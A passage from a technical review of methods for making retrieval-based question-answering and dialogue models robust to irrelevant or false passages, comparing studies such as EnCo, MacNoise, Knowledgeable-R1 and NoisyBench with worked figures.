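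EnCo performed better than competing models when the graph was damaged. Wang and colleagues corrupted the test set of DuConv, a collection of Chinese conversations about films, and measured BLEU-1. This is the percentage of words in the model's reply that also appear in the human reply, with a penalty for short replies. The comparison model used the same language model and graph but not EnCo's training.

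| Test data | Comparison model | EnCo |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.91 | 40.10 |
| 30% of names in the graph deleted | 32.91 | 37.42 |
| 30% of names in the graph replaced | 31.77 | 36.11 |
| Conversation rewritten by ChatGPT with realistic errors | 31.58 | 34.07 |

Replacing names in the graph lowered the comparison model's BLEU-1 score by 18% and EnCo's by 10%. Of the tests run on the four systems, this one came closest to testing them with false knowledge. But BLEU-1 has the same weakness as unigram F1, because a reply that names the wrong director can still match most of the words in the human's reply.

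It is also unclear which part of the training helped. On unchanged conversations about music, EnCo's score fell from 39.39 to 36.59 without training on replies to the paraphrases, and to 36.02 without the contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues did not report the same comparison with a damaged graph. Training with missing facts may have made the model depend less on the graph, which would also protect it when some facts are wrong. The human raters judged fluency, coherence and informativeness, but not whether replies were true.

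### Why the noise is mostly irrelevant text

The following made-up examples show what each design might supply in a conversation about huskies.

| System | What the training corrupts | Typical bad input | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The ranking | A sentence about homes for retired racing dogs | No |
| K2R with the dial | The knowledge sentence | A sentence about the history of bowling | No |
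| GLM-Dialog | The set of passages | An entry on the Washington Huskies sports teams | No |
| EnCo | Names in the conversation and graph | A claim that huskies come from Brazil | Yes, but the model doesn't learn to reply to it |

Irrelevant text is a popular form of corruption because a computer can pick a random sentence from a dataset without checking any facts, and the original human reply is still a good training target. Liu and colleagues' NOVA, the 2026 question-answering method, also trains on mixtures of good and bad passages, but its training questions come with known answers, whereas conversation datasets such as Wizard of Wikipedia record only what a person chose to say.

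An irrelevant sentence is also much easier for the model to detect than a relevant but false one. A sentence about bowling doesn't belong in a conversation about huskies, so the model can learn to ignore it by comparing the two. The sentence about Starbucks passes that comparison because it answers the question. To reject it, the model would need some knowledge of huskies or another passage that contradicts it.

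A developer could build such examples from EnCo's name swaps by changing the fact but keeping the original conversation and human reply. Copying the false name would then count as a mistake. But this might also teach the model to override its sources even when it hasn't learned the correct answer.

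## Can a model learn to resist passages that look right but are false?

Work on training models to resist false passages has mainly used question answering, where researchers can falsify a passage and still know the correct answer. The training helps, but the models still repeat many falsehoods, and some become slightly worse at using true passages.

### What carries over to dialogue

Question-answering systems and knowledge-grounded dialogue systems both write their responses from retrieved passages, so training that stops a model from copying a false name into an answer should also make it less likely to copy one into a conversational reply.

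The effect may not be the same size in dialogue. Most of these studies measure exact match, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer. Conversation has no single correct reply, so a model can avoid a falsehood by changing the subject, or mix one false claim with several true ones. Training examples are also harder to make for dialogue. A developer can falsify a passage and still train on the correct answer to a question, but the human reply in a conversation may never mention the altered fact, in which case the model learns nothing about that fact from the example.

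People also bring false beliefs into a conversation. Someone who asks how huskies adapted to the heat of Brazil may get passages that repeat the mistake, because the search looks for text similar to the question. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) compares this effect to an echo chamber and introduces CoRM-RAG, which trains a passage scorer to handle queries distorted by users' biases. The other experiments below use ordinary test questions, so they don't cover this problem.

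### How researchers make false passages

The simplest method is a name swap like EnCo's. Longpre and colleagues published a widely used version in 2021:

1. Choose a question whose answer is a person, organisation, place, date or number.
2. Find the retrieved passages that contain the answer.
3. Replace the answer in some of those passages with a random name of the same type.
4. Keep the original answer as the correct one.

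A swapped passage stays on topic and is usually false, but the swap often leaves clues. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that 27.5% of the swapped passages in a small sample no longer fitted their context. In one, Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret with his wife Gaye Raymond, because the swap changed Roy Raymond's name but not his wife's. Another refers to the "between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season". A swap can also leave a statement true, for instance by replacing Samuel Clemens with his pen name, Mark Twain.

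Hong and colleagues therefore built a second set, MacNoise, by asking language models to rewrite the passages as fiction. Each rewrite had to be about as long as the original and give a different answer to the question. In the rewrite about Victoria's Secret, the founders are John Thompson and his wife Gaye Thompson. None of the rewrites in the sample clashed with their context. Just under half changed the answer and a few details around it, and about a fifth rewrote most of the passage.

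Rewriting a passage to make it false can also go wrong, because the new version may be true. In one published example, the question is when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and the original passage describes their 1995 title. GPT-4 rewrote it to describe a 2020 title with a 13–3 record, which really happened. The test would therefore penalize a model for believing a supposedly false passage that is more up to date than the original.

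### A detector trained alongside the answerer

Hong and colleagues started with FiD, a question-answering model that encodes each passage separately and then writes an answer from all the encodings. They added a small detector that reads each encoding and estimates the probability p that the passage was altered. Because the detector and the answerer share an encoder, training the detector should also help the answerer tell true passages from false ones.

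Training minimises the sum of three losses. The answer loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability:

L_answer = −ln P(correct answer | question, passages)

The detection loss is the same binary cross-entropy that GLM-Dialog uses, except that the labels mark altered passages instead of useful ones. Most passages are originals, so a detector could do fairly well on this loss by calling everything genuine. The contrastive loss discourages that by comparing the altered passages with the whole set:

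L_contrast = −ln [ Σ_altered exp(p) / Σ_all exp(p) ]

Suppose one of five passages is false. If the detector gives all five the same probability, the contrastive loss is ln 5 = 1.61. If it gives the false one a probability of 1 and the others 0, the loss falls to 0.90. In a test on 256 questions, average accuracy with altered passages was 38.2% without a detector, 43.0% with the first two losses and 44.3% with all three, so the contrastive loss added only about three correct answers.

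The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-3.5 in this way, so they tried two kinds of prompt. In one, they asked GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages before answering. In the other, they gave it the output of FiD's detector. The table shows exact-match scores on 1,830 questions from Natural Questions, by the share of passages altered. Without passages, FiD scored 14.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 36.8%.

| System | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
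|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD with the detector | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to find altered passages | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with the detector's verdicts | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

With 35% of passages altered, the detector raised FiD's accuracy by 5.8 points, or about 106 questions, a gain too large to attribute to the choice of questions. It barely reduced accuracy when every passage was genuine. GPT-3.5 gained 4.4 points but still did worse than it had without any passages. Some of its gain may not come from detecting falsehoods, since the detector's verdicts also raised its score by 3.1 points when no passages were altered.

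Even a perfect detector could not have restored the original scores. Only about half of the passages contained the answer, so altering 35% of all passages meant altering three quarters of the useful ones. If each useful passage had the same chance of alteration, at least 48% of the questions had no passage left with the correct answer. If the models answered those questions from memory and the rest as accurately as before, FiD would score about 40% and GPT-3.5 about 45%. By this rough estimate, FiD came close to the best possible result at 36.4%, while GPT-3.5 fell far short at 28.6%. Hong and colleagues blame the false passages the detector missed and GPT-3.5's strong tendency to follow its prompt.

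It isn't clear how the detector recognises a false passage. It judges each passage separately, so it can't use disagreements between them. It also has no information about a passage's source, unlike a model given the credibility labels of Pan and colleagues. It can therefore rely only on the model's memory and clues in the wording. With 25% of passages altered, the detector caught 64.8% of the altered ones, although the model could answer only 14.7% of the questions from memory. Recognising a wrong name is easier than recalling the right one, but a gap this large suggests that the detector relied partly on awkward wording where names had been swapped.

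### Harder falsehoods and unfamiliar questions

MacNoise replaces the clumsy swaps with rewrites by language models. Hong and colleagues trained a new detector on rewrites by GPT-3.5-turbo and tested it on rewrites by GPT-4, a stronger model. They also tested it on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions it had not been trained on. The table gives exact match on 256 questions from each set, with 35% of passages altered.

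| Questions and alterations | Model | No passages | Passages only | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, swapped names | FiD | 12.1 | 28.1 | 38.3 |
| Natural Questions, swapped names | GPT-3.5 | 32.0 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| Natural Questions, MacNoise | FiD | 12.1 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Natural Questions, MacNoise | GPT-3.5 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| TriviaQA, MacNoise | FiD | 4.3 | 35.9 | 48.1 |
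| TriviaQA, MacNoise | GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 43.0 | 53.1 |

The rewrites misled GPT-3.5 more than the swapped names did. On Natural Questions, the detector's benefit to FiD shrank from about ten points to less than two points, a difference of four questions. On TriviaQA, the detector helped both models by more than ten points, so the training transferred to new questions. But GPT-3.5 again did better with no passages.

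The detector seemed to cope well with MacNoise. On Natural Questions, at least 96% of the passages it flagged were altered, and it caught between 63% and 69% of the altered passages. But it may have learned to recognise machine-written text. Language models wrote every false passage in MacNoise, while the true passages came from Wikipedia, and the prompt asked for a completely different style from the original. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the data is artificial. They did not report a useful control, which would be to have GPT-4 rewrite true passages without changing the facts and then count how many the detector rejects.

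The type of falsehood used in training mattered. The detector had to train on both swapped names and rewrites to handle both. A developer can't easily list every kind of falsehood in advance, so a detector may do worse on real misinformation than on either test.

### When false passages are rare

A detector that looks accurate in these tests could reject many true passages in practice. Hong and colleagues falsified between 15% and 35% of the passages in the tests and adjusted the training data to match each level. They argue that a developer could match the real share of false passages by sampling the web, though they also say this share is unknown and keeps changing.

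Two measures describe the detector. Recall is the share of false passages that it catches, and precision is the share of rejected passages that are really false. With 25% of passages altered, recall was 64.8% and precision was 95.8%. Precision depends on how common false passages are. If b is the share of passages that are false, R is recall, and F is the share of true passages that the detector wrongly rejects,

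precision = R b / [ R b + F (1 − b) ]

Solving for F with the published figures gives 0.95%, so the detector wrongly rejected about one true passage in 105. The table applies these error rates to 10,000 passages. Only the first row comes from a real test, and the others are calculated.

| Share of passages that are false | False passages caught | True passages rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
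| 25% | 1,620 | 72 | 95.8% |
| 10% | 648 | 86 | 88% |
| 2% | 130 | 94 | 58% |
| 0.5% | 32 | 95 | 25% |

If 2% of passages are false, about 42% of the rejected passages are true. A 20-turn conversation with five passages per turn would contain two false passages on average. The detector would catch 1.3 of them and reject 0.9 true ones.

The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when falsehoods become rarer. The TriviaQA results with swapped names give this some support. Precision fell from 94.4% when 35% of passages were altered to 80.4% when 15% were. The published counts imply that the detector wrongly rejected 1.9% of true passages in one case and 2.6% in the other, so precision fell mostly because there were fewer falsehoods to find.

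Low precision sometimes does little harm. In the 2% row, the detector still keeps 99% of true passages, and losing one matters little if another passage contains the same fact. The loss is worse when the rejected passage is the only one that contradicts a popular myth. A developer could reject only passages with a very high p, which would keep more true passages but also more false ones.

### Teaching a summariser to leave the falsehood out

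Some systems use a small model to summarise the retrieved passages before a larger model answers, mainly to save computing time. The summariser can also filter out bad passages. Kim (2025) trains one to do this in the master's thesis *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. The thesis classifies bad passages as either irrelevant or factually wrong, a simpler scheme than that of RAAT, an earlier method for training models on noisy passages.

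When at least two retrieved passages contain the correct answer, the training procedure falsifies at most one of them. If there are N such passages, each has a probability of 1/(N + 1) of being falsified, and there is the same probability that none is. To falsify a passage, the procedure hides the answer, and the language model RoBERTa fills the gap with something else. GPT-3.5-turbo then writes a summary using only the passages that still contain the correct answer. The small model receives all the passages and learns to reproduce that summary, leaving out any false claim.

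With four useful passages, for example, one becomes false in 80% of cases, leaving three true ones. With two, a false passage leaves only one true one. False passages are never in the majority, so the summariser could learn to trust whatever most passages agree on, which is the weakness of CrEst.

Kim tested the summariser on three sets of questions by giving it one true passage and then adding a false one. Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions from the summaries. In the table, "ordinary training" means training on the retrieved passages without any falsified ones.

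| Question set | One true passage, noisy training | False passage added, noisy training | False passage added, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 51.9 | 49.1 | 47.7 |
| TriviaQA | 74.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| PopQA | 66.3 | 54.0 | 53.8 |

After training on falsified passages, the model correctly answered about 20 more of the 1,417 questions in Natural Questions, 40 more of the 2,966 in TriviaQA and only one more of the 413 in PopQA. The false passage did the most damage on PopQA, possibly because that dataset includes many obscure subjects, and a model that has never learned a fact has little basis for choosing between two passages.

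### Moving the passages into the model's reasoning

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to make models more sceptical without training them. Their method, Passage Injection, works with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It places the retrieved passages inside the model's reasoning instead of in the prompt next to the question, where they normally go, because reasoning models sometimes catch mistakes in their earlier steps.

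In one example, a passage puts Northern Ireland in the United States. The model repeated this error when the passage was in the prompt but corrected it when the passage was in the reasoning. Tang and colleagues also tested the method on ConFiQA, a set of questions whose passages contain swapped names. It improved the scores of all three sizes of Qwen3, an open reasoning model, and gave a smaller improvement to a fourth model that had learned to reason by imitating another model's output.

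Placing passages in the reasoning also means adding an instruction on how to use them, so Tang and colleagues tested the instruction separately. With ordinary search results, the instruction alone raised the smallest Qwen3 model's average F1 score from 32.5 to 38.6, and also placing the passages in the reasoning raised it to 40.3, so most of this model's gain came from the instruction. For the largest Qwen3 model, the instruction alone slightly lowered the score, from 40.6 to 39.8, while the full method raised it to 43.4. On falsified passages, the instruction alone again helped less than the full method.

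The method did not make the models reject good evidence. When every passage was correct, the larger models did about as well as usual, and the smallest did slightly better. Their output also became much shorter, so the improvement probably didn't come from longer checking. On one set of questions, the largest Qwen3 model averaged 1,199 characters instead of 2,267. But the method can only draw on what a model has already learned, so moving the passage won't help if the model never learned which country Northern Ireland belongs to.

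### Rewarding a model for trusting its memory

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to use that knowledge. The model tries several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A standard method called GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely when it has a positive advantage, meaning its reward is above average. If a convincing false passage misleads the model on every attempt, all the rewards are zero, so no answer is above average and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

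*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces a system called Knowledgeable-R1 that fills this gap. The system compares answers the model gives without seeing any passages with answers it gives after reading them. Suppose four answers from memory are right and earn a reward of 1, while four based on a false passage are wrong and earn 0. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the answers from memory get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training then makes the answers from memory more likely, even when the model is given the false passage.

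When the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right, training instead rewards answers based on the passage and penalizes answers from memory. The designers reduce this penalty because passages are usually helpful, and the model might otherwise stop using its memory altogether. In one training run, the penalty fell to 1% of its normal size within eight steps. Answers based on good passages still earn their full reward, so the model still has a reason to use those passages.

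The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on ConFiQA. Half of the training examples had false passages.

| Questions | Passage | No passages, before training | Passages, before training | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | True | 31.7 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| Single fact | False | 32.3 | 11.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| Several linked facts | True | 27.7 | 65.7 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
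| Several linked facts | False | 25.9 | 13.5 | 26.9 | 43.9 |

When the passages were false, Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy was 17 points higher than GRPO's on questions about several linked facts. The gain on single facts was only 3.4 points, and Knowledgeable-R1 still did slightly worse there than the untrained model did without passages. In another test, increasing the number of misleading passages from one to eight lowered its accuracy only from 43.9% to 40.1%.

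The 17-point advantage shrank to 9.3 points when a quarter of the training passages were false, and to 3.0 when only 1% were. The researchers interpret the remaining 3-point gain as evidence that the model had learned to recognise unreliable passages, not just that passages are often wrong. The steep drop suggests that it had learned some of both.

### When the passage is right and the memory is wrong

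A model that learns to discount retrieved passages may also reject a true one that corrects its outdated knowledge. It may be unable to tell a false passage from a true update, since both are on topic and contradict what it learned. This could defeat much of the purpose of retrieval, which is supposed to supply recent facts.

Whether a model should trust a passage over its own memory when they disagree depends on how often each is wrong. In an invented example, the model's memory is wrong on 20% of questions, 2% of passages are false, and the two are never wrong together. They then disagree on 22% of questions, and the passage is right in 20 out of 22 disagreements, or 91%. If 25% of passages are false, the passage is right in only 20 out of 45 disagreements, or 44%. Training on a large share of false passages could therefore teach a model to trust its memory too much for ordinary use, if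 false passages are rarer there.

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, used false passages to teach the opposite lesson. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who developed posterior reweighting.) They wanted developers to be able to correct a model's outdated facts by supplying new text. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, uses the following training targets:

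| Passage supplied | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Contains the correct answer | The correct answer |
| Altered to contain a false answer | The false answer |
| Irrelevant or missing | The answer the model gave from memory before fine-tuning |

When a passage placed two members of Pink Floyd in the Rolling Stones, the fine-tuned model answered "The Rolling Stones". Li, Rawat and colleagues counted this as a success, but Hong and colleagues would count it as a failure. The inputs are similar in both studies, so the target answer determines whether the model learns to follow a false passage or resist it.

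The researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to ignore even useful passages, because it often pairs an irrelevant passage with the correct answer. After this training, the language model PaLM 62B followed a false passage only 15% of the time on questions whose answers it already knew. When the researchers used cleaner data and made the model's own answers the targets for irrelevant passages, the rate rose to 52%, without any false passages in training. K2R's dial and GLM-Dialog both keep the human reply as the target when the passage is irrelevant, so they could have the same side effect.

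Training on false answers did not seem to make the models memorise them. When Li, Rawat and colleagues later asked the same questions without passages, the share of answers that matched the false ones rose from 6.1% to 7.2% in the worst case and hardly changed for the largest models. By contrast, in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on false facts cut its accuracy to 10.8%, compared with 28.8% after fine-tuning on true ones. The results may differ because knowledge-aware fine-tuning supplies a passage that explains each false answer, so the model can learn to read the answer from the passage instead of memorising it.

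A model that learns to resist false passages may also reject true ones, so researchers need to measure its accuracy with both. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) proposes averaging the two accuracies. A model that always copies its answer from the passage gets 100% with true passages and 0% with false ones, for an average of 50%. If the model's memory is right 40% of the time and it always knows when to trust the passage, it gets 100% and 40%, for an average of 70%. The average gives true and false passages equal weight, so a model with a higher average can still do worse where false passages are rare.

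Knowledgeable-R1 resisted false passages better than GRPO but was sometimes less accurate with true ones. On questions about several linked facts, it averaged 59.5%, compared with 52.3% for GRPO, scoring 17.0 points higher with false passages and 2.5 points lower with true ones. It therefore does better overall on these questions only if more than about 13% of them come with false passages. This threshold is calculated from the published scores and would be different for other questions. On questions about single facts, Knowledgeable-R1 did better with both true and false passages.

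The study also groups questions by whether the model's memory was right and whether the passage was right. The next table shows the two cases in which only one of them was right.

| Questions | Memory | Passage | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with several false claims | Right | False | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| Passages with several false claims | Wrong | True | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Single fact | Right | False | 62.5 | 66.0 |
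| Single fact | Wrong | True | 72.0 | 73.1 |

The paper labels the figures in the first pair of rows differently in two places, and the heading here follows its main results. On the first set of questions, Knowledgeable-R1 became much better at resisting false passages but slightly worse at accepting corrections. On the second, it improved a little at both. The loss can be larger with other models. On questions about several linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B given true passages scored 73.8% with Knowledgeable-R1, compared with 78.1% after GRPO.

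Developers can adjust the balance between using true passages and resisting false ones. In one test, doubling the weight on answers that use the passages raised accuracy with true passages from 75.5% to 78.0% and lowered accuracy with false ones from 37.3% to 32.7%. GRPO scored lower on both measures, at 77.4% and 19.7%. The researchers kept equal weights as their default because they considered false passages the greater danger.

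These results suggest that rejecting true passages does some harm, but fairly little, at least in question answering. They do not isolate the case that matters most for outdated knowledge, in which a model confidently remembers something that is no longer true. When a model's memory is wrong in these tests, it may never have learned the fact and be guessing, which would make it easier to correct. A model that confidently remembers last year's prime minister could be much more likely to reject a correction. Testing this would require true passages about facts that changed after the model's training, mixed with false passages about facts that didn't.

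When its sources conflict, a dialogue system could also mention the disagreement and give the date of the newer source, so that the user can see both claims and check them. Exact match doesn't reward this kind of answer. Hong and colleagues cite earlier question-answering systems that handle such conflicts by declining to answer or giving several answers.

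## Do current models still need this training?

Researchers developed most of these training methods on models that are now small or several years old, and newer models might handle bad passages without special training. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of training question-answering models and concluded that elaborate methods matter less as models improve. But in *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that distracting text badly damaged the performance of much stronger models. Both studies mainly concern irrelevant or unhelpful text, so they provide little evidence about false passages.

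### Training on imperfect search results

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned models on four sets of questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and WebQuestions. For each question, a search of Wikipedia returned 20 passages. Several of the training methods differ only in which passage goes with each training question, and the target is always the correct answer:

- **Golden:** the most relevant passage that contains the answer, or the top search result if none does.
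- **Top result:** the first search result, whether or not it contains the answer.
- **Random:** any one of the search results.
- **Irrelevant:** a passage that the search returned for a different question.
- **RetRobust:** a varying mixture of top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages, a method that Yoran and colleagues published in 2024.

Training on "random" passages is milder than it sounds, because the passages still come from search results for the question. Many will be on topic, and some will contain the answer.

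RAAT and IRM change the training objective instead. Both show the model the same question with passages of different quality and penalize it for doing much better with some than with others. In RAAT, which Fang and colleagues published in 2024, the model sees one good passage and three bad ones, and the loss is

L = L_max + w (L_max − L_min)²

Here L_max and L_min are the largest and smallest losses, and w sets the strength of the penalty. IRM stands for invariant risk minimization. Ding and colleagues used a version that adds up the losses R for every kind of passage and penalizes their variance:

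L = Σ R + β Var(R)

In an invented example, the loss is 0.4 with a good passage, 0.8 with a weak one and 1.8 with an irrelevant one. If w and β are both 1, the RAAT loss is 1.8 + 1.4² = 3.76 and the IRM loss is 3.0 + 0.35 = 3.35. If the model then gets worse at using the good passage and its loss there rises to 0.6, the IRM loss rises to 3.48, as it should, but the RAAT loss falls to 3.24 because the gap between the highest and lowest losses has narrowed. RAAT can therefore reward a model for getting worse at using good evidence. IRM could do the same if β were large enough.

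### Smaller differences between methods

The table shows average exact match across the four sets of questions for two generations of the Llama and Qwen models.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Golden | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Top result | 41.7 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Random | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
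| Irrelevant | 39.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| RetRobust | 40.7 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

IRM was easily the best method for Llama-2, but for Llama-3 it did worse than training on random passages, and RAAT did worse still. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra penalties may hinder a model that already handles noise well.

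The gap between the best and worst methods in the table fell from 7.4 points to 4.8 between the two Llama models, and from 2.3 to 1.6 between the two Qwen models. These gaps are calculated from the individual results because the paper's summary percentages are inconsistent. The percentages for the Qwen models include an eighth method, which discards every question whose search failed to find the answer, but the Llama-3 percentage excludes it. The Llama-2 percentage doesn't match the results with or without that method.

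The conclusion that elaborate methods have lost their value rests on narrow evidence, mainly IRM's result with Llama-2. With the Qwen models, the best elaborate method beat random passages by only 0.6 points in both generations, so there was little advantage to lose. About half of IRM's lead with Llama-2 came from WebQuestions, where it answered 32 more questions correctly on a test of only 278. IRM also led on the other three sets.

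Ding and colleagues also trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they compared only golden, top-result, random and RetRobust passages for these. On Natural Questions, the gap between the best and worst of these four was 3.1 points for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.7 for one with 3 billion, and 2.3 for Llama-3-70B, so it did not shrink steadily with model size. With Llama-3-70B, RetRobust beat random passages by 2.1 points, so mixing the passages carefully may still be worthwhile for some large models.

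### What the models learned from training

Every method in the table beat no training. Llama-3's score rose by 11 points even with irrelevant passages. The model may mostly have learned the answer format of each dataset rather than how to cope with noise, since exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Llama-3's average score on Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA rose by 13.8 points when it trained on random passages for each dataset's own questions, but by only 3.0 points when it trained only on HotpotQA. If the model had learned a general ability to ignore bad passages, more of the gain should have carried over from HotpotQA to the other datasets.

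Ding and colleagues think newer models need less training partly because their confidence better predicts whether they are right. They measured confidence as the mean probability of the tokens in an answer, the same score posterior reweighting uses for its trial replies. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama-2 was more confident when wrong (95.8%) than when right (93.8%). The untrained Llama-3 averaged 91.3% when wrong and 97.5% when right.

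This improvement would make little difference to posterior reweighting. With the β of 0.4 that Li and colleagues chose, raising confidence from 91.3% to 97.5% multiplies a passage's weight by only 1.03. Llama-3 also still benefited from training. Training on random passages widened the gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers from 6 points to 13, and IRM widened it to 15.

### Text that resembles the task

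To test stronger models, Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench, which contains 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. Some questions require the model to answer from documents, and others test mathematics, science or logic. NoisyBench also includes customer-service tasks that involve using software tools, and multiple-choice tests for social bias and for attitudes such as a wish to survive.

Each question comes in four versions: on its own, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with text that looks relevant but doesn't help. The relevant-looking text came from the original datasets for document questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it for the other questions. Lee and colleagues discarded text that changed the correct answer or gave it away.

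| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Relevant-looking text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |

Relevant-looking text lowered all five models' scores the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the other three conditions but scored below gpt-oss-120b with relevant-looking text, so the model that scores highest on clean questions doesn't always score highest with distractors.

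The scores are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst results. Each mean is 11 divided by the sum of 1/score for the 11 datasets. Gemini's ordinary average fell 23 points, from 80.2 to 57.0, while its harmonic mean fell 30.

Gemini's losses were also very uneven. Relevant-looking text lowered its score from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, whose questions require facts from several documents. On the same dataset, gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4. The lowest MultihopRAG scores are somewhat doubtful, because the paper reports two scores for the untrained Qwen3-30B with this kind of text, 28.0 in one table and 61.0 in another. The losses on other tasks are still large, but the discrepancy makes the overall figures less certain.

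Lee and colleagues also found that when the distracting text was more similar to the question, models reasoned for longer but answered less accurately. Longer distractors did not have the same effect on reasoning length. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into trying to use text that didn't help answer the question.

### Imitating answers or learning by trial and error

Lee and colleagues then trained three of the models to resist distractors. Their training set, NoisyInstruct, combines questions and answers with distracting text, hints, or both. A language model wrote the hints, and another check removed any that gave away the answer.

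They compared two main kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answer and the helpful information. In reinforcement learning, which again used GRPO, the model received a reward when another model judged its final answer correct.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it by remembering the answer or guessing, without separating useful text from distractions. Lee and colleagues therefore added a "rationale-aware reward". The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which a judge model compares with the hint. The model earns the extra reward only if the two match.

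The following scores are for relevant-looking text.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, both rewards | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised training made both Qwen models much worse. For instance, Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics fell from 14.4 to 9.3 after supervised training but rose to 27.2 after reinforcement learning with the answer reward. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing skills as it learns new ones. Reinforcement learning may disturb the model's existing reasoning less because it trains the model on answers it wrote itself.

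Supervised training did help the DeepSeek model. Its score of 6.3 before training mostly reflects one very bad result, 0.8 on a retail customer-service task, but its ordinary average also rose, from 26.8 to 34.7. Imitation may do less harm to a model that starts with weaker skills.

The rationale-aware reward beat the answer reward alone for all three models and all three kinds of distractor, but by only about two points when the distractor was relevant-looking text. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 32.7 in the paper's first set of results and 24.6 in its second, a difference of about eight points. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing because it recurs so often, but its size is uncertain.

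The full method improved Qwen3-4B by 8.8 points and Qwen3-30B by 2.8. This fits Ding and colleagues' argument that stronger models benefit less, but two models are limited evidence.

The rationale-aware reward probably would not help against misinformation. It trains the model to find and rely on text that seems to help with the question, and in training that text is a hint meant to be helpful. A false passage written to answer the user's question would look much like a hint. For the model to learn not to rely on such passages, training would need to include false hints and give no reward for repeating them.

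### Why the two studies disagree

Ding and colleagues mostly compare one trained model with another, whereas Lee and colleagues measure how much a model's performance drops when distractors appear. Two training methods can produce almost the same score even if noise greatly harms both models, and Ding and colleagues report no noise-free condition that would reveal this harm.

Their noise is also easier to handle. A Wikipedia search usually returns something useful, and the model can find a short factual answer in one of five passages. NoisyBench adds text that resembles the task but doesn't help with it, and its tasks often need many steps of reasoning, where an early distraction can cause errors in later steps.

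The results for supervised training probably differ as much because of the training data as because of the noise. Ding and colleagues trained ordinary chat models to give short answers to the kind of question used in the test. Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models on a broad collection of tasks and tested them on other datasets, so those models had more existing ability to lose and less chance to learn the expected style of answer.

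These results suggest that simple fine-tuning on the top search results is worth trying before anything more elaborate if a developer's search returns mostly true passages. Reinforcement learning looks safer for a reasoning model that has to work through distracting text.

### Irrelevant text and models released in 2026

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. More recent models seem to cope well with some kinds of irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding context unrelated to the task changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by half a point or less, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers, which is the illusion in the title. For example, if 50 answers in 1,000 change from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only half a point even though 95 answers have changed.

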